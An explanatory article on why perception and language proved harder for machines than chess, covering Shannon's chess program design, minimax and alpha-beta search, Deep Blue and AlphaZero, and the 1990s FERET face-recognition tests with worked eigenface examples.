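# Why Seeing, Recognising and Understanding Language Proved Harder for Machines than Chess

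## What separates a game with fixed rules from seeing and understanding

Computers became good at things people find difficult, such as chess, algebra and proofs in logic, long before they could do what small children do without apparent effort. In 1997, when a computer beat the world chess champion, no machine could reliably recognise a face from a year-old photograph, transcribe a telephone conversation, or answer an ordinary question asked in ordinary words. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described it in the 1980s. Much of the gap has since closed. In a University of Washington lecture, Krishna (2026) said that a program can now name what is in a picture in about a millisecond, with no fixed limit on the categories. Any explanation of why the gap stayed open for so long has to start from a difference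 between the two sorts of task.

### Closed and open domains

A closed domain is a task whose possible situations, permitted actions and standard of success are all fixed in advance. An open domain is a task whose inputs and relevant facts nobody can list in advance. Four questions help to place a task:

1. Does the program have an exact and complete description of the situation?
2. Is there a list of permitted actions, or a rule that produces one?
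3. Is there a definition of success?
4. Can a program check whether a result meets that definition?

Any chess position can be written down completely as a short list of numbers, as the mathematician Claude Shannon showed in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Each square is either empty or holds one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which makes 13 possibilities. Shannon wrote an empty square as 0, White's pieces as 1 (a pawn) to 6 (the king), and Black's as -1 to -6. A position is then 64 small whole numbers, plus one for whose turn it is and a few for facts the board does not show, such as whether a king has already moved and so lost the right to castle. Nothing else affects the position, so the numbers stay the same if the lighting in the hall or the shape of the pieces changes.

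A chess position usually has about thirty legal moves, and short routines can list them. For a bishop, the program checks the squares along a diagonal one at a time. It lists a move to each empty square. If it reaches an opposing piece, it lists the capture and stops. It also stops at a piece of its own side or the edge of the board. It then does the same on the other three diagonals. After listing the moves of every piece, the program tries each one and removes those that leave its own king in check. Detecting checkmate takes little extra code, since it is a position in which the king is under attack and the list of legal moves is empty.

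Chess is still hard for a machine. Shannon estimated that about 10^120 games could follow from the opening position, and that a machine examining one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A program that had only the rules and picked legal moves at random usually lost to him within four or five moves. The four questions measure how completely people can state a task to a machine, not how much work the task then takes.

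### The same questions put to a photograph

A program receives a small grey photograph of a friend's face, 100 points wide and 100 high, as 10,000 whole numbers, each giving the brightness of one point from 0 for black to 255 for white. A University of Washington lecture on face recognition also uses a picture of this size as its example. The number of possible pictures of this size is a 1 followed by about 24,000 zeros, while Shannon roughly estimated the number of chess positions as a 1 followed by 43 zeros.

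Size is probably the lesser difficulty. A 5 in the fourth place of Shannon's list always means a white queen on its home square. A brightness of 140 at one point, or pixel, of the photograph may come from a cheek, a wall or a sleeve, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which. If the camera moves slightly to the left, every part of the scene lands on a different pixel, so the number that recorded the edge of an eyebrow now records forehead. Nearly all of the 10,000 numbers change, although the photograph still shows the same friend. A Stanford (2025) lecture gives this as its first example of what makes recognition hard: "All pixels change when the camera moves!" Two chess positions are the same only if all their numbers match, but two photographs of the same person taken a second apart can differ in nearly every number.

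Camera position is only one source of change. Course notes from Seoul National University add lighting, backgrounds that an object blends into, and variety within a class such as chairs. A good recogniser has to ignore any combination of these and still respond to what distinguishes one class from another.

The four questions have different answers when the task is to identify a face. The program has exact numbers, but they describe the light that reached the camera rather than the person who stood in front of it. There may be a list of permitted answers. The University of Washington lecture separates "closed-world" identification, where the face must belong to someone in a known set, from general identification, where the right answer may be "unknown". Success means giving the right name, but the fact that settles which name is right lies outside the picture. A program cannot check the answer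 either, because a routine that could confirm from the numbers alone that the face is Anna's would already be the face recogniser that researchers were trying to build. Researchers therefore have people label the test pictures beforehand, which lets a program mark the test but does not help it check its answer for a new photograph.

Language poses a similar problem. Suppose someone asks, "Can I still get to Leeds tonight?" The text is specified as exactly as a chess position, but the answer depends on the hour, the trains, the weather, where the speaker is, whether the speaker has a car, and many other things. Almost any sentence is a permitted reply, but a good one serves a purpose that the question doesn't state.

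The boundary is not sharp, as Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). His criteria for a "well structured" problem are close to the four questions: a definite test for a solution, a mechanical way to apply it, and a representation of every state and every legal move. He also required that all of this take a feasible amount of computing, a condition that even chess does not fully meet. A best move exists in principle, but no machine can calculate it, so programs use an approximate score, and the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. Simon concluded that choosing one move is well structured but playing a whole game is not.

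He was right that closed and open are the ends of a scale. Chess and the photograph are still far apart on it, because the uncertainty in chess is about which move is good, while the position, the moves and checkmate are exact. Researchers can also move a task along the scale. Limiting a vision program to the ten digits, or a question-answering program to airline timetables, makes the task much less open. Using a camera to read a real chessboard makes chess more open. In poor light and with an unfamiliar set of pieces, getting the 64 numbers is itself an open task, which chess programs left to people.

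### Rules written by hand and settings learned from examples

A programmer can write the bishop routine because the rule for bishops already exists in words. Shannon wrote down chess judgement in the same way. His evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without searching further, counted 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It took off half a point for each badly placed pawn, added a tenth for each available move, and subtracted the opponent's total. He admitted that the half and the tenth were rough estimates. He thought the chief weakness of such a program was that it would not learn from its mistakes, so somebody had to rewrite it to make it play better.

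Shannon also sketched an alternative, in which a second program would vary the numbers in the formula and keep the values that won the most games. Learned settings rest on the same idea. The programmer fixes the general form of the calculation, and examples, known as training data, determine the numbers in it. To build a cat recogniser, people label thousands of photographs "cat" or "no cat". The program starts with arbitrary settings, computes an answer for a photograph and compares it with the label. If the answer is wrong, a correction procedure shifts the settings slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the programmers test the program on photographs from outside the collection, because a program that had merely stored its examples would score perfectly on the collection and fail on other photographs.

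Krishna points out that the procedure for sorting a list of numbers is easy to write out, but there is no obvious way to write one for recognising a cat. A rule such as "two pointed ears above a round head" fails when the cat turns its back or curls up, and it lets in some dogs. The program also needs a rule for recognising an ear from brightness numbers, and that rule runs into the same difficulties. In many systems of the 1990s, people chose by hand which measured properties of the input the program would use, called features (the distance between the eyes, for example), and training data then determined how much weight each one carried.

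### What researchers expected in the 1960s

Shannon hoped that work on chess would help solve more important problems. He listed machines for translating languages alongside machines for routing telephone calls among those that might be possible in the "immediate future". Several founders of AI were more confident still. According to a 1983 history quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellect.

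Simon forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was thirty years too early. His best-known forecast, that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", is usually dated to a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser found it in a 1960 essay about the future of jobs. In that essay, Simon expected the division of labour to follow comparative advantage, so that people would keep the tasks in which the machines' superiority was smallest. He thought these would include work in "relatively rough" surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, and face-to-face services. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes another passage from the essay, in which Simon says the human advantage lies in the flexible use of brain, senses and hands, and in legs that can carry them over rough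 ground. Simon's timing was badly wrong, but he had noticed which work would be the last to go, although he attributed this to relative cost and did not expect machines to be incapable of it.

Shannon said in 1961 that long calculations were easy for computers, while pattern recognition, judgement and insight were unusually difficult. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in which 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years and 42 per cent thought it would take more than fifty.

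In the summer of 1966, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to make a computer see. *The Summer Vision Project* (1966), a memo by the mathematician Seymour Papert dated 7 July, sets out a plan for eleven named people to build "a significant part of a visual system", though people sometimes tell the story as if MIT had meant to solve vision in one summer. The programs were to divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the regions, and finally name the objects by matching them against a stored vocabulary. In July the scenes would contain only balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, each face of one colour or texture, on a plain background. Cigarette packs with writing on them and cylindrical batteries would be added in August, followed by tools and cups.

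Papert's method used hand-written rules throughout. A program would look for connected regions with constant surface properties, trace their outlines and break each outline into segments. A cylinder, for example, would appear as one smooth convex face next to another bounded by two parallel lines and two parallel curves. Rules of the form "if a region fits this pattern, take this action" would handle the remaining steps. The July scenes are close to a closed domain, with a short list of possible objects and no clutter. Each step planned for August removes one of the restrictions that simplify them. A programmer who wrote code for the project that summer describes a surviving memo on it, *Summer Vision Programs*, as of no technical interest.

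### The reversal

By the early 1970s MIT and Stanford had connected television cameras and robot arms to their computers. Moravec recalls in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that pure reasoning programs did their jobs about as well and as quickly as first-year college students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed altogether. He judged the robot programs much worse at this than a six-month-old child. Papert's group had planned to deal with roughly the same kind of scene in July 1966.

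Moravec gave the observation its standard wording in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it was "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests" or at checkers, but difficult and perhaps impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He explained the difference in terms of evolution. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), Steven Pinker, a psychologist who studies language, made the broader claim that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". He meant that problems hard for people had turned out to be easy for machines, and the other way round. Chess was still unfinished when Moravec wrote, and a computer did not win a match against the world champion until 1997.

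## Chess: how Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997

IBM built Deep Blue to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, which it did in 1997. Its basic method was game-tree search, which Shannon had described in 1950. The program works through possible sequences of moves and replies, and an evaluation function scores the positions where the search stops.

### Searching a tree with nine end positions

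Suppose White has three possible moves, A, B and C, and Black has three possible replies to each. That gives nine end positions. The program usually cannot follow the game to checkmate, so it stops at these positions and scores each one with its evaluation function. The scores are in pawns, and a higher score is better for White.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score passed back |
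|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 4 | 3 |
| B | 1, 7, 9 | 1 |
| C | 6, 2, 8 | 2 |

Black chooses the reply and wants a low score, so move A is worth 3 to White, B is worth 1 and C is worth 2. White wants a high score and plays A. Programmers call this procedure minimax, because the program takes the minimum wherever Black is to move and the maximum wherever White is. The 9 in the table doesn't affect the choice, since White would get it only if Black blundered. In a deeper tree, the program alternates these two steps level by level until it reaches the position on the board.

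Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with less work. The program scores all three replies to A and finds that A guarantees White 3. It then scores the first reply to B, which gives 1. Black can now hold White to 1 or less after B, so B cannot be better than A, and the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to C gives 6, so C could still be better than A. The second gives 2, so the program skips the third. It has scored six positions instead of nine.

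How much work this saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If the reply worth 2 had come first after C, the program would have had to score only five positions. If it had taken the moves in the order B, C, A, with Black's best reply always last, it would have had to score all nine. A program needs a quick way of guessing which moves are good before it searches them. Deep Blue tried captures first, starting with low-valued pieces taking high-valued ones, and then the other moves, starting with those nearest the centre of the board.

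### The arithmetic of looking twelve half-moves ahead

Chess programmers count a move by White and the reply by Black as two half-moves, although players call the pair one move. With about 35 legal moves in a position, there are 35 positions after one half-move, 1,225 after two and 35^12, or about 3.4 × 10^18, after twelve. In its longer searches against Kasparov in 1997, Deep Blue examined 126 million positions a second on average. At that rate, scoring every position after twelve half-moves would take about 850 years. *Research Re* (2024) calculates that a program examining a million positions a second, without skipping any, could search only five or six half-moves deep within tournament time limits.

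The computer scientist Donald Knuth proved how much alpha-beta can save at best. *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Decision in Computer Chess* (2011) sets out the theorem. If every position has b moves, the tree is n half-moves deep, and the program always happens to try the best move first, the number of end positions it must score is

b^⌊n/2⌋ + b^⌈n/2⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding n/2 down and up. For the small tree, b is 3 and n is 2, which gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, the same five positions as above. For chess at a depth of twelve it gives 35^6 + 35^6 − 1, or about 3.7 × 10^9, which is roughly double the square root of the full number. Deep Blue could get through that many in half a minute.

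In three minutes, about the usual time for a tournament move, Deep Blue could examine 2.3 × 10^10 positions, six times the theoretical minimum for a search of that depth. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, gave a similar figure in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, saying that one search covered 20 billion moves "or something like that". Some excess over the minimum is unavoidable, because reaching it requires always trying the best move first, and a program that could do that would not need to search. Extra speed also increases depth only slowly, because even with perfect move ordering, each further half-move multiplies the work by about six on average.

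### The machine and its 8,000 features

In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) described the machine they had designed. It had 30 general-purpose processors, each controlling 16 specialised chess chips, 480 chips in all. One processor acted as master and searched the first few levels of the tree of possible moves. It passed the resulting positions to the other processors, which searched a few levels further and passed the positions they reached to the chips. A chip usually searched four or five half-moves deeper, then followed captures and some checks until the position was quiet, because a score taken in the middle of an exchange can be badly wrong. If White's queen has just taken a defended pawn, a count of the pieces puts White a pawn ahead, but Black can take the queen on the next half-move.

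Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so 480 of them could in principle have searched about a billion. They averaged only 126 million because alpha-beta search is hard to divide among chips. The positions one chip can skip depend on scores that another is still calculating. Campbell and colleagues estimated that the full machine was about 8 per cent efficient in positions full of threats and 12 per cent in quiet ones.

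In three minutes, Deep Blue searched to an average full-width depth of 12.2 half-moves, meaning that it covered every line of play to that depth except those that alpha-beta had ruled out. The designers wanted a full-width search to guard against simple mistakes. They also wanted the machine to look much further along lines in which one side has few sensible replies, such as a series of checks, because an earlier machine of theirs had lost a correspondence game to a player who calculated deeper. In their tests, these extensions typically reduced the full-width depth by two half-moves. The designers estimated that in two positions from the 1997 match, a smaller version of the machine followed some lines to a depth of about 40 half-moves.

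The evaluation function was a sum of the values of about 8,000 features, each a pattern that the chip could detect on the board. Some were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square. Others took several facts together, and the designers used the value of rooks on files (the board's eight columns) as their worked example. For each file and each side the chip established:

- whether an enemy pawn stood on the file;
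- which of four kinds of obstruction a rook would meet there;
- whether one of the side's own pawns stood on it;
- whether none, one or two of the side's rooks were on it and clear of its own pawns;
- how close the file was to the centre, in four grades.

That makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations, and the chip looked up a value for each in a table. A rook behind its own pawn normally counts for little, but a pawn that can capture an enemy pawn may soon leave the file, so the machine gave the rook about half the value it would have on an open file. The designers called this refinement critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. A good club player could have explained the idea in a sentence, but somebody still had to notice that the machine lacked it, define it in terms a chip could test and choose a number for it.

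Grandmasters did much of that work. After losing to Kasparov in 1996, the team judged that the search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation, raising the number of features from about 6,400 to over 8,000. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), IBM had the grandmaster Joel Benjamin working full-time on the machine's chess from August 1996, nine months before the match. Benjamin had earlier beaten a small version of Deep Blue 2–0. The team added features to correct faults found in the 1996 games and in test games against him. They set the great majority of the values by hand. An exception was the values for pawns sheltering the king, which the team raised before the match after a program that compared the machine's choices with expert ones showed they were systematically too low.

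People supplied other chess knowledge directly. Benjamin and three other grandmasters compiled a book of about 4,000 opening positions, and the team checked each one by letting the machine search it overnight. When a game left the book, Deep Blue used a database of 700,000 grandmaster games to give a bonus worth up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had often chosen with good results. For the end of the game, it had stored results for every position with five or fewer pieces.

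### The matches of 1996 and 1997

Kasparov and Deep Blue played six games in Philadelphia in February 1996. The machine won the opening game, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion under tournament conditions. Kasparov then won three games and drew two, taking the match 4–2.

The rematch ran from 3 to 11 May 1997 in New York. Kasparov won the first game and lost the second, and the next three were draws. He lost the sixth game in 19 moves after a known opening mistake on move seven, so Deep Blue won the match 3.5–2.5.

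The second game shows both what deep search can do and where it fails. Deep Blue passed over a move that won material quickly and played a quiet bishop move that kept Kasparov from getting any activity in return. Kasparov thought only the world's best players could find it and suggested that a human might have intervened. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, the score of Deep Blue's first choice fell during the search, so the machine spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of the usual three and searched deep enough to find the reasons for preferring the bishop move. Later in the game it gave Kasparov a chance to force a draw by endless checks, a sequence that ran slightly beyond its search depth. Kasparov missed it too and resigned.

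Six games are a small sample, and one of Kasparov's two losses came from an opening slip. Schaeffer and Plaat concluded that the match did not make Deep Blue the better player, because they thought Kasparov had played better chess but failed to convert his chances. They also pointed out that IBM was both sponsor and opponent. Kasparov asked for ten more games, but IBM retired the machine, so whether it was stronger than him was never settled. The question matters little now because later programs have far surpassed both.

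### What chess made possible

Deep Blue depended on all the features that make chess a closed domain. The rules are few and exact, so Deep Blue's designers could build them into its chips. Each chip contained an 8-by-8 array of circuits, in effect a small chessboard, that worked out all the legal moves at once.

Chess also happens to have few enough moves in each position for a deep search to be practical. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, compared it with Go, a board game with up to 361 moves in a position. If every position had 361 moves, a search twelve half-moves deep would have to examine at least 4.4 × 10^15 end positions, even with perfect move ordering, and Deep Blue would have taken more than a year per move.

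Chess players had also spent centuries putting their judgement into words, and a rough numerical version of that judgement works well once a deep search has dealt with the immediate threats. Go is a closed domain too, with rules as exact as those of chess, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that nobody managed to write successful rules for scoring its positions. In a closed domain, a program can search without misreading the situation, but people may still be unable to say what a good position looks like.

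Deep Blue did not have to see the board, because a member of IBM's team sat opposite Kasparov, made the machine's moves and typed in his replies. IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company's account of the project, has a photograph of Joe Hoane, one of the designers, with Kasparov during the rematch. The machine's chess knowledge was no use outside chess. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) says that applying Deep Blue's method to another problem would take many adaptations, with no guarantee of success.

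### The argument over what the victory meant

Within weeks, AI researchers were disagreeing about whether the result mattered to their field. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, Drew McDermott (1997) wrote that the machine was unintelligent because it was so narrow. It could win a game of chess, but it could not recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. He also admitted that he had been wrong a year earlier, when he told his students that computers would need many years to challenge the best players.

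McDermott rejected the more popular objection, that Deep Blue merely searched blindly and did not understand chess. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to build it from small steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that brain cells presumably work that way too. A grandmaster's skill, for example, might consist largely of comparing the position with 10,000 others that he or she has studied. People call that insight because the right position simply comes to mind, and players cannot observe most of what their own brains do. A computer doing the same thing would appear to be checking laboriously through a list. McDermott called Deep Blue "a 'little bit' intelligent", since it had a great deal of knowledge about a tiny subject.

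In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) criticised the research on computer chess. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. McCarthy thought computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies. He thought the machines' need for many millions of times as much computing as a human player uses showed how little researchers understood. Moravec, who estimated the brain's computing very differently, would have disputed that figure.

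McCarthy named three human habits that programs would need for harder problems, and which tournament programs had abandoned or never acquired. People consider only a few promising moves, while programs since about 1969 had examined all of them, because early programs sometimes discarded good ones. People who find that a move fails in one position usually dismiss it in similar ones, while programs rejected the same moves millions of times. People also divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and study each before considering how they interact. McCarthy illustrated this with chess on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play it almost as well as the ordinary game, but a program of 1997 would face so many moves that it could not look far ahead. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computing, perhaps one second a move on identical machines.

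IBM's website said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence, apparently because the company took the term to mean imitating human thought. In *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, Richard Korf replied that the field had always been broader than that. Minimax came from the game theory of the 1940s, but the techniques at the core of Deep Blue, scoring unfinished positions with a formula and skipping branches with alpha-beta pruning, were among the first that AI produced. Korf suspected that IBM avoided the label because AI had a bad reputation. He warned that if every successful branch of AI stopped being called AI, the field would be left with its failures and untested ideas.

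Korf's paper appeared in AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), a collection of papers from a workshop on the match, alongside others such as *Deep Blue is Still an Infant* and *Chess Isn't Tough Enough*. Korf and McCarthy were answering different questions and could both be right. The methods did come from AI, and in twenty years of making them faster, researchers had learned little about problems with too many moves to examine, or with no list of moves at all. McDermott's point about narrowness bears most directly on faces and speech, since recognising a chess piece is the same kind of task as recognising a face or a spoken word.

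### Learning by self-play

Twenty years later, a program reached a higher standard without grandmasters' advice. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind built. Its programmers gave it the rules but no opening book, scoring formula or human games. They replaced the hand-made evaluation function with a neural network, a program of many simple connected units whose connection strengths are learned from examples. From each position, the network calculated a probability for each legal move and a number v between −1 and +1 that estimated the result of the game.

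AlphaZero searched selectively, repeatedly following lines of play from the current position. At each step it favoured moves that the network rated as probable, that had led to good values on earlier runs, or that it had tried only a few times. When it reached a new position, it averaged the network's estimate of that position into the values of the moves that led there. After many runs, it chose from the moves that the search had visited most.

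Training began with random settings, and the program played both sides. At the end of a game the rules gave the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training procedure then adjusted the network so as to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the result. If the network valued a position at +0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the error was (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term compares the network's move probabilities, p, with each move's share of visits in the search, π. It shrinks as p gets closer to π, so the network learns to give high probability immediately to moves that the search favoured only after long calculation. The last term keeps the network's settings, θ, from growing too large. A better network improved the next searches, which gave it better examples to learn from.

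After four hours of training, AlphaZero was ahead of Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs. In a 100-game match at a minute a move, the fully trained version won 28 games, 25 of them as White, and drew the other 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The four hours are a misleading measure of the effort, though, because 5,000 of Google's specialised processors were generating games throughout. Each position also took far more arithmetic than one of Deep Blue's, so AlphaZero did not play with the modest computation that McCarthy had wanted.

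McCarthy was still partly vindicated. AlphaZero played well by concentrating on promising moves, as humans do and tournament programs had stopped doing. The same algorithm, trained separately for each game, also beat the best programs at Go and at shogi, the Japanese form of chess. McCarthy had also said that a Go program absolutely had to divide the board into parts. Nobody wrote such a procedure into AlphaZero, which learned whatever it needed of that kind.

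*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong. Self-play removed the need for people to write down chess judgement, but it still relied on a closed domain, a limit that matters for the period's other problems. AlphaZero could produce unlimited training data because the rules of a game generate legal positions and determine the result of every finished game. No comparable rules will generate photographs of a friend's face, each labelled with the right name.

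Conventional programs have since adopted learned evaluation too. Stockfish still searches with alpha-beta, but a neural network now scores its positions. The release notes for Stockfish 19, from 2026, report training on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's approach. According to the notes for the previous version, that version searches over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware and is stronger than any human even on old or cheap machines. Stockfish beat a newcomer named Reckless 59–41 in the final of the main championship for chess programs, which ran from January to April 2026. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* counts this as the program's twelfth title in a row.

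The best chess programs now beat people so easily on equal terms that organisers take pieces away from the computer. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's leading grandmasters, lost a 2025 match of very fast games 14–2 to a version of Leela that started without a knight. He then lost 9.5–4.5 to one that started without a rook. Slow games give people a better chance, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) announced a match at tournament speed, with Leela missing a knight, against the grandmaster who had tuned Deep Blue. In November 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), 19 strong players competed for prize money against the program, usually with an extra rook, in games of 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. The organisers said it was no longer certain that a master would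 win with such an advantage, although everyone had assumed so for decades.

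## Faces: the US government's recognition tests of 1994 to 1997

In the early 1990s, research papers on face recognition regularly reported scores above 95 per cent. The US Department of Defense wanted the technology for its work against the drug trade, and paid for tests that used the same pictures for every program. The Face Recognition Technology (FERET) programme held these tests in August 1994, March 1995 and September 1996, and some groups took the last one in March 1997. By then the best programs could reliably match two photographs from the same sitting, but they often failed when the second photograph was taken at a later date.

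### Eigenfaces

Most early programs looked for parts of the face, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, and measured the distances between them. They often lost track of these points when the view changed. In *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, Turk and Pentland (1991) at MIT let the training pictures determine what to measure. Their method uses principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the direction in which a cloud of points spreads out most, then the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread, and so on.

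In the version that FERET's organisers used as a yardstick, the program works as follows:

1. It shifts, turns and scales each picture so that the eyes fall on fixed pixels, then masks the hair and background. A given pixel now shows roughly the same part of every face.
2. It treats the picture as a list of numbers. A picture 128 pixels square gives 16,384 numbers, or one point in a space of 16,384 dimensions.
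3. It averages all the training pictures and subtracts this average face from each one.
4. It finds the main directions in which the remaining differences vary, and keeps the strongest few.
5. It records each known person's position along those directions, which takes only a few numbers.
6. It does the same for a new picture and chooses the nearest known person.

In step 4, the first direction is the list of numbers u, of length one, that makes

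λ = (1/M) Σ (u · Φₙ)²

as large as possible. M is the number of training pictures, and Φₙ is the nth picture minus the average. Each direction has one number per pixel, so a computer can display it as a picture. It looks like a ghostly face, which Turk and Pentland called an eigenface, after the mathematical term eigenvector. Finding the directions head-on means working with a table of 16,384 by 16,384 numbers, which was too much for their computers. But 16 pictures can differ in at most 15 independent directions, so the program can solve a table of 16 by 16 and build the eigenfaces by mixing the training pictures in the proportions it gives.

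A four-pixel picture is enough to show the procedure. Suppose two pixels fall on the cheeks and two on the eye sockets, and the program stores the faces of four people.

| Person | Cheeks | Eye sockets | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 130, 130 | 90, 90 | 20 | 0 |
| Ben | 110, 110 | 70, 70 | −20 | 0 |
| Carla | 125, 125 | 75, 75 | 0 | 10 |
| David | 115, 115 | 85, 85 | 0 | −10 |

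The average face is 120, 120, 80, 80. Anna is 10 brighter than average everywhere and Ben 10 darker, so the faces vary most in overall brightness, and the first direction is (½, ½, ½, ½). Carla has lighter cheeks and darker eye sockets than average, and David the reverse, which gives a second direction of (½, ½, −½, −½). To get a coordinate, the program multiplies each of a picture's differences from the average by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. Anna's first coordinate is 10 × ½ added four times, or 20.

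A new photograph has pixel values 129, 131, 86 and 88. Subtracting the average leaves 9, 11, 6 and 8, so the coordinates are (9 + 11 + 6 + 8)/2 = 17 and (9 + 11 − 6 − 8)/2 = 3. Its distance from Anna, at (20, 0), is √(3² + 3²), or about 4. Carla is 18 away, David 21 and Ben 37, so the program answers "Anna". If the nearest person were too far away, it could answer "unknown". It can also reject a picture that the eigenfaces reproduce badly, since it probably does not show a face.

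Turk and Pentland photographed 16 people in every combination of three lightings, three head sizes and three head tilts. They gave the program one picture of each person and used seven eigenfaces. It named the right person in 96 per cent of cases when the lighting varied, 85 per cent when the tilt varied and 64 per cent when the size varied. Making the program stricter could eliminate the errors, but it then rejected as unknown 19 per cent of the pictures with varied lighting and 60 per cent of those with varied size. The program took about 0.4 seconds a face on an ordinary workstation, which was fast for its time. They claimed accuracy only for constrained surroundings such as an office or a household.

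### How the tests worked

Phillips, Moon and colleagues (1998) described the third test in *The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms*, a report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. By July 1996, photographers had taken 14,126 pictures of 1,199 people in 15 sessions. They took two frontal views at each sitting, asking for a different expression in the second. For 200 sets of pictures, they added a third frontal view with a different camera and lighting. Some people came back to be photographed again months or years later. The organisers gave researchers part of the collection to develop their programs and kept the rest hidden.

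The gallery, the set of known faces, held one frontal picture each of 1,196 people. Each research group ran its own program at its own site, under supervision, with three days to finish. The picture files had random names, and the groups had to complete all training beforehand. Each program had to produce nearly 12.7 million similarity scores, one for every pairing of 3,323 pictures with 3,816 others. The organisers could then calculate how the program would have done on any subset of people or pictures.

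Ten of the twelve entries were given the positions of the eyes, so they did not have to find the face. Only MIT and the University of Southern California (USC) entered fully automatic programs. Given a second picture of someone from the same sitting, the best fully automatic program ranked the right person first 78 per cent of the time in 1994, with a gallery of 317 people. The figure was 93 per cent in March 1995 with 831 people, fell to 87 per cent in September 1996 with 1,196, and reached 95 per cent in March 1997.

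Scores were far lower on pictures taken on a different date. USC's program scored 57 to 58 per cent in both March 1995 and March 1997, while MIT's rose from 39 to 51 per cent. The later test had a bigger gallery and, unlike the earlier one, included pictures taken more than a year apart, so staying level was some achievement for USC. Picking a name at random would succeed less than once in a thousand tries, so the programs had learned a great deal about faces, but they still failed on more than two pictures in five.

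FERET also scored a second task, verification, in which the program checks a claimed identity, as a passport officer does. The program can refuse a genuine claim or accept a false one, and making it stricter increases the first kind of mistake and reduces the second. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where both are equally common. *The FERET Verification Testing Protocol for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Rizvi, Phillips and Moon, 1998) reports this rate for each kind of picture, using the programs that received eye positions.

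The last column of the table comes from *Face Recognition with Local Binary Patterns* (2004), in which Ahonen, Hadid and Pietikäinen reran eigenfaces on the same sets of pictures. They warned that their software does not reproduce the original test's figures exactly.

| Second picture | Number tested | Equal error rate: best program | Equal error rate: average | Eigenfaces naming the right person (2004 rerun) |
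|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sitting, new expression | 1,195 | 1% | 4% | 85% |
| Same day, other camera and lighting | 194 | 6% | 16% | 65% |
| Another date | 722 | 12% | 19% | 44% |
| At least a year later | 234 | 14% | 23% | 22% |

With year-old pictures, even the best program in 1997 would have rejected about one in seven honest claimants and accepted one in seven impostors. Identification is harder because the right picture has to score higher than every other face in the gallery, not just pass a threshold.

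One of the organisers' two baseline programs compared the aligned pictures pixel by pixel. On pictures from the same sitting its equal error rate was 4 per cent, the same as the average for all the programs. Two photographs taken in one sitting are so alike that matching them hardly requires face recognition, so almost any method would look good on a test built only from such pairs.

### Why the published scores had been so high

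*The FERET database and evaluation procedure for face-recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Wechsler and colleagues, 1998) gave several reasons for the earlier results. Most papers used pictures of fewer than 50 people. The face was usually in a fixed position, so the program did not have to find it or correct its size. Few papers shared a set of pictures, and fewer still followed a standard procedure that kept training pictures apart from test pictures.

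A program finds the right person more easily in a small gallery. If each wrong person has one chance in a thousand of looking more like the new picture than the right person does, a program with 49 wrong people to choose from succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. With 1,195 it succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, although it compares faces equally well. The real drop is smaller because the confusions are not independent (a blurred picture resembles many people at once). Groups also improved their programs between tests, so the FERET scores could rise while the gallery grew.

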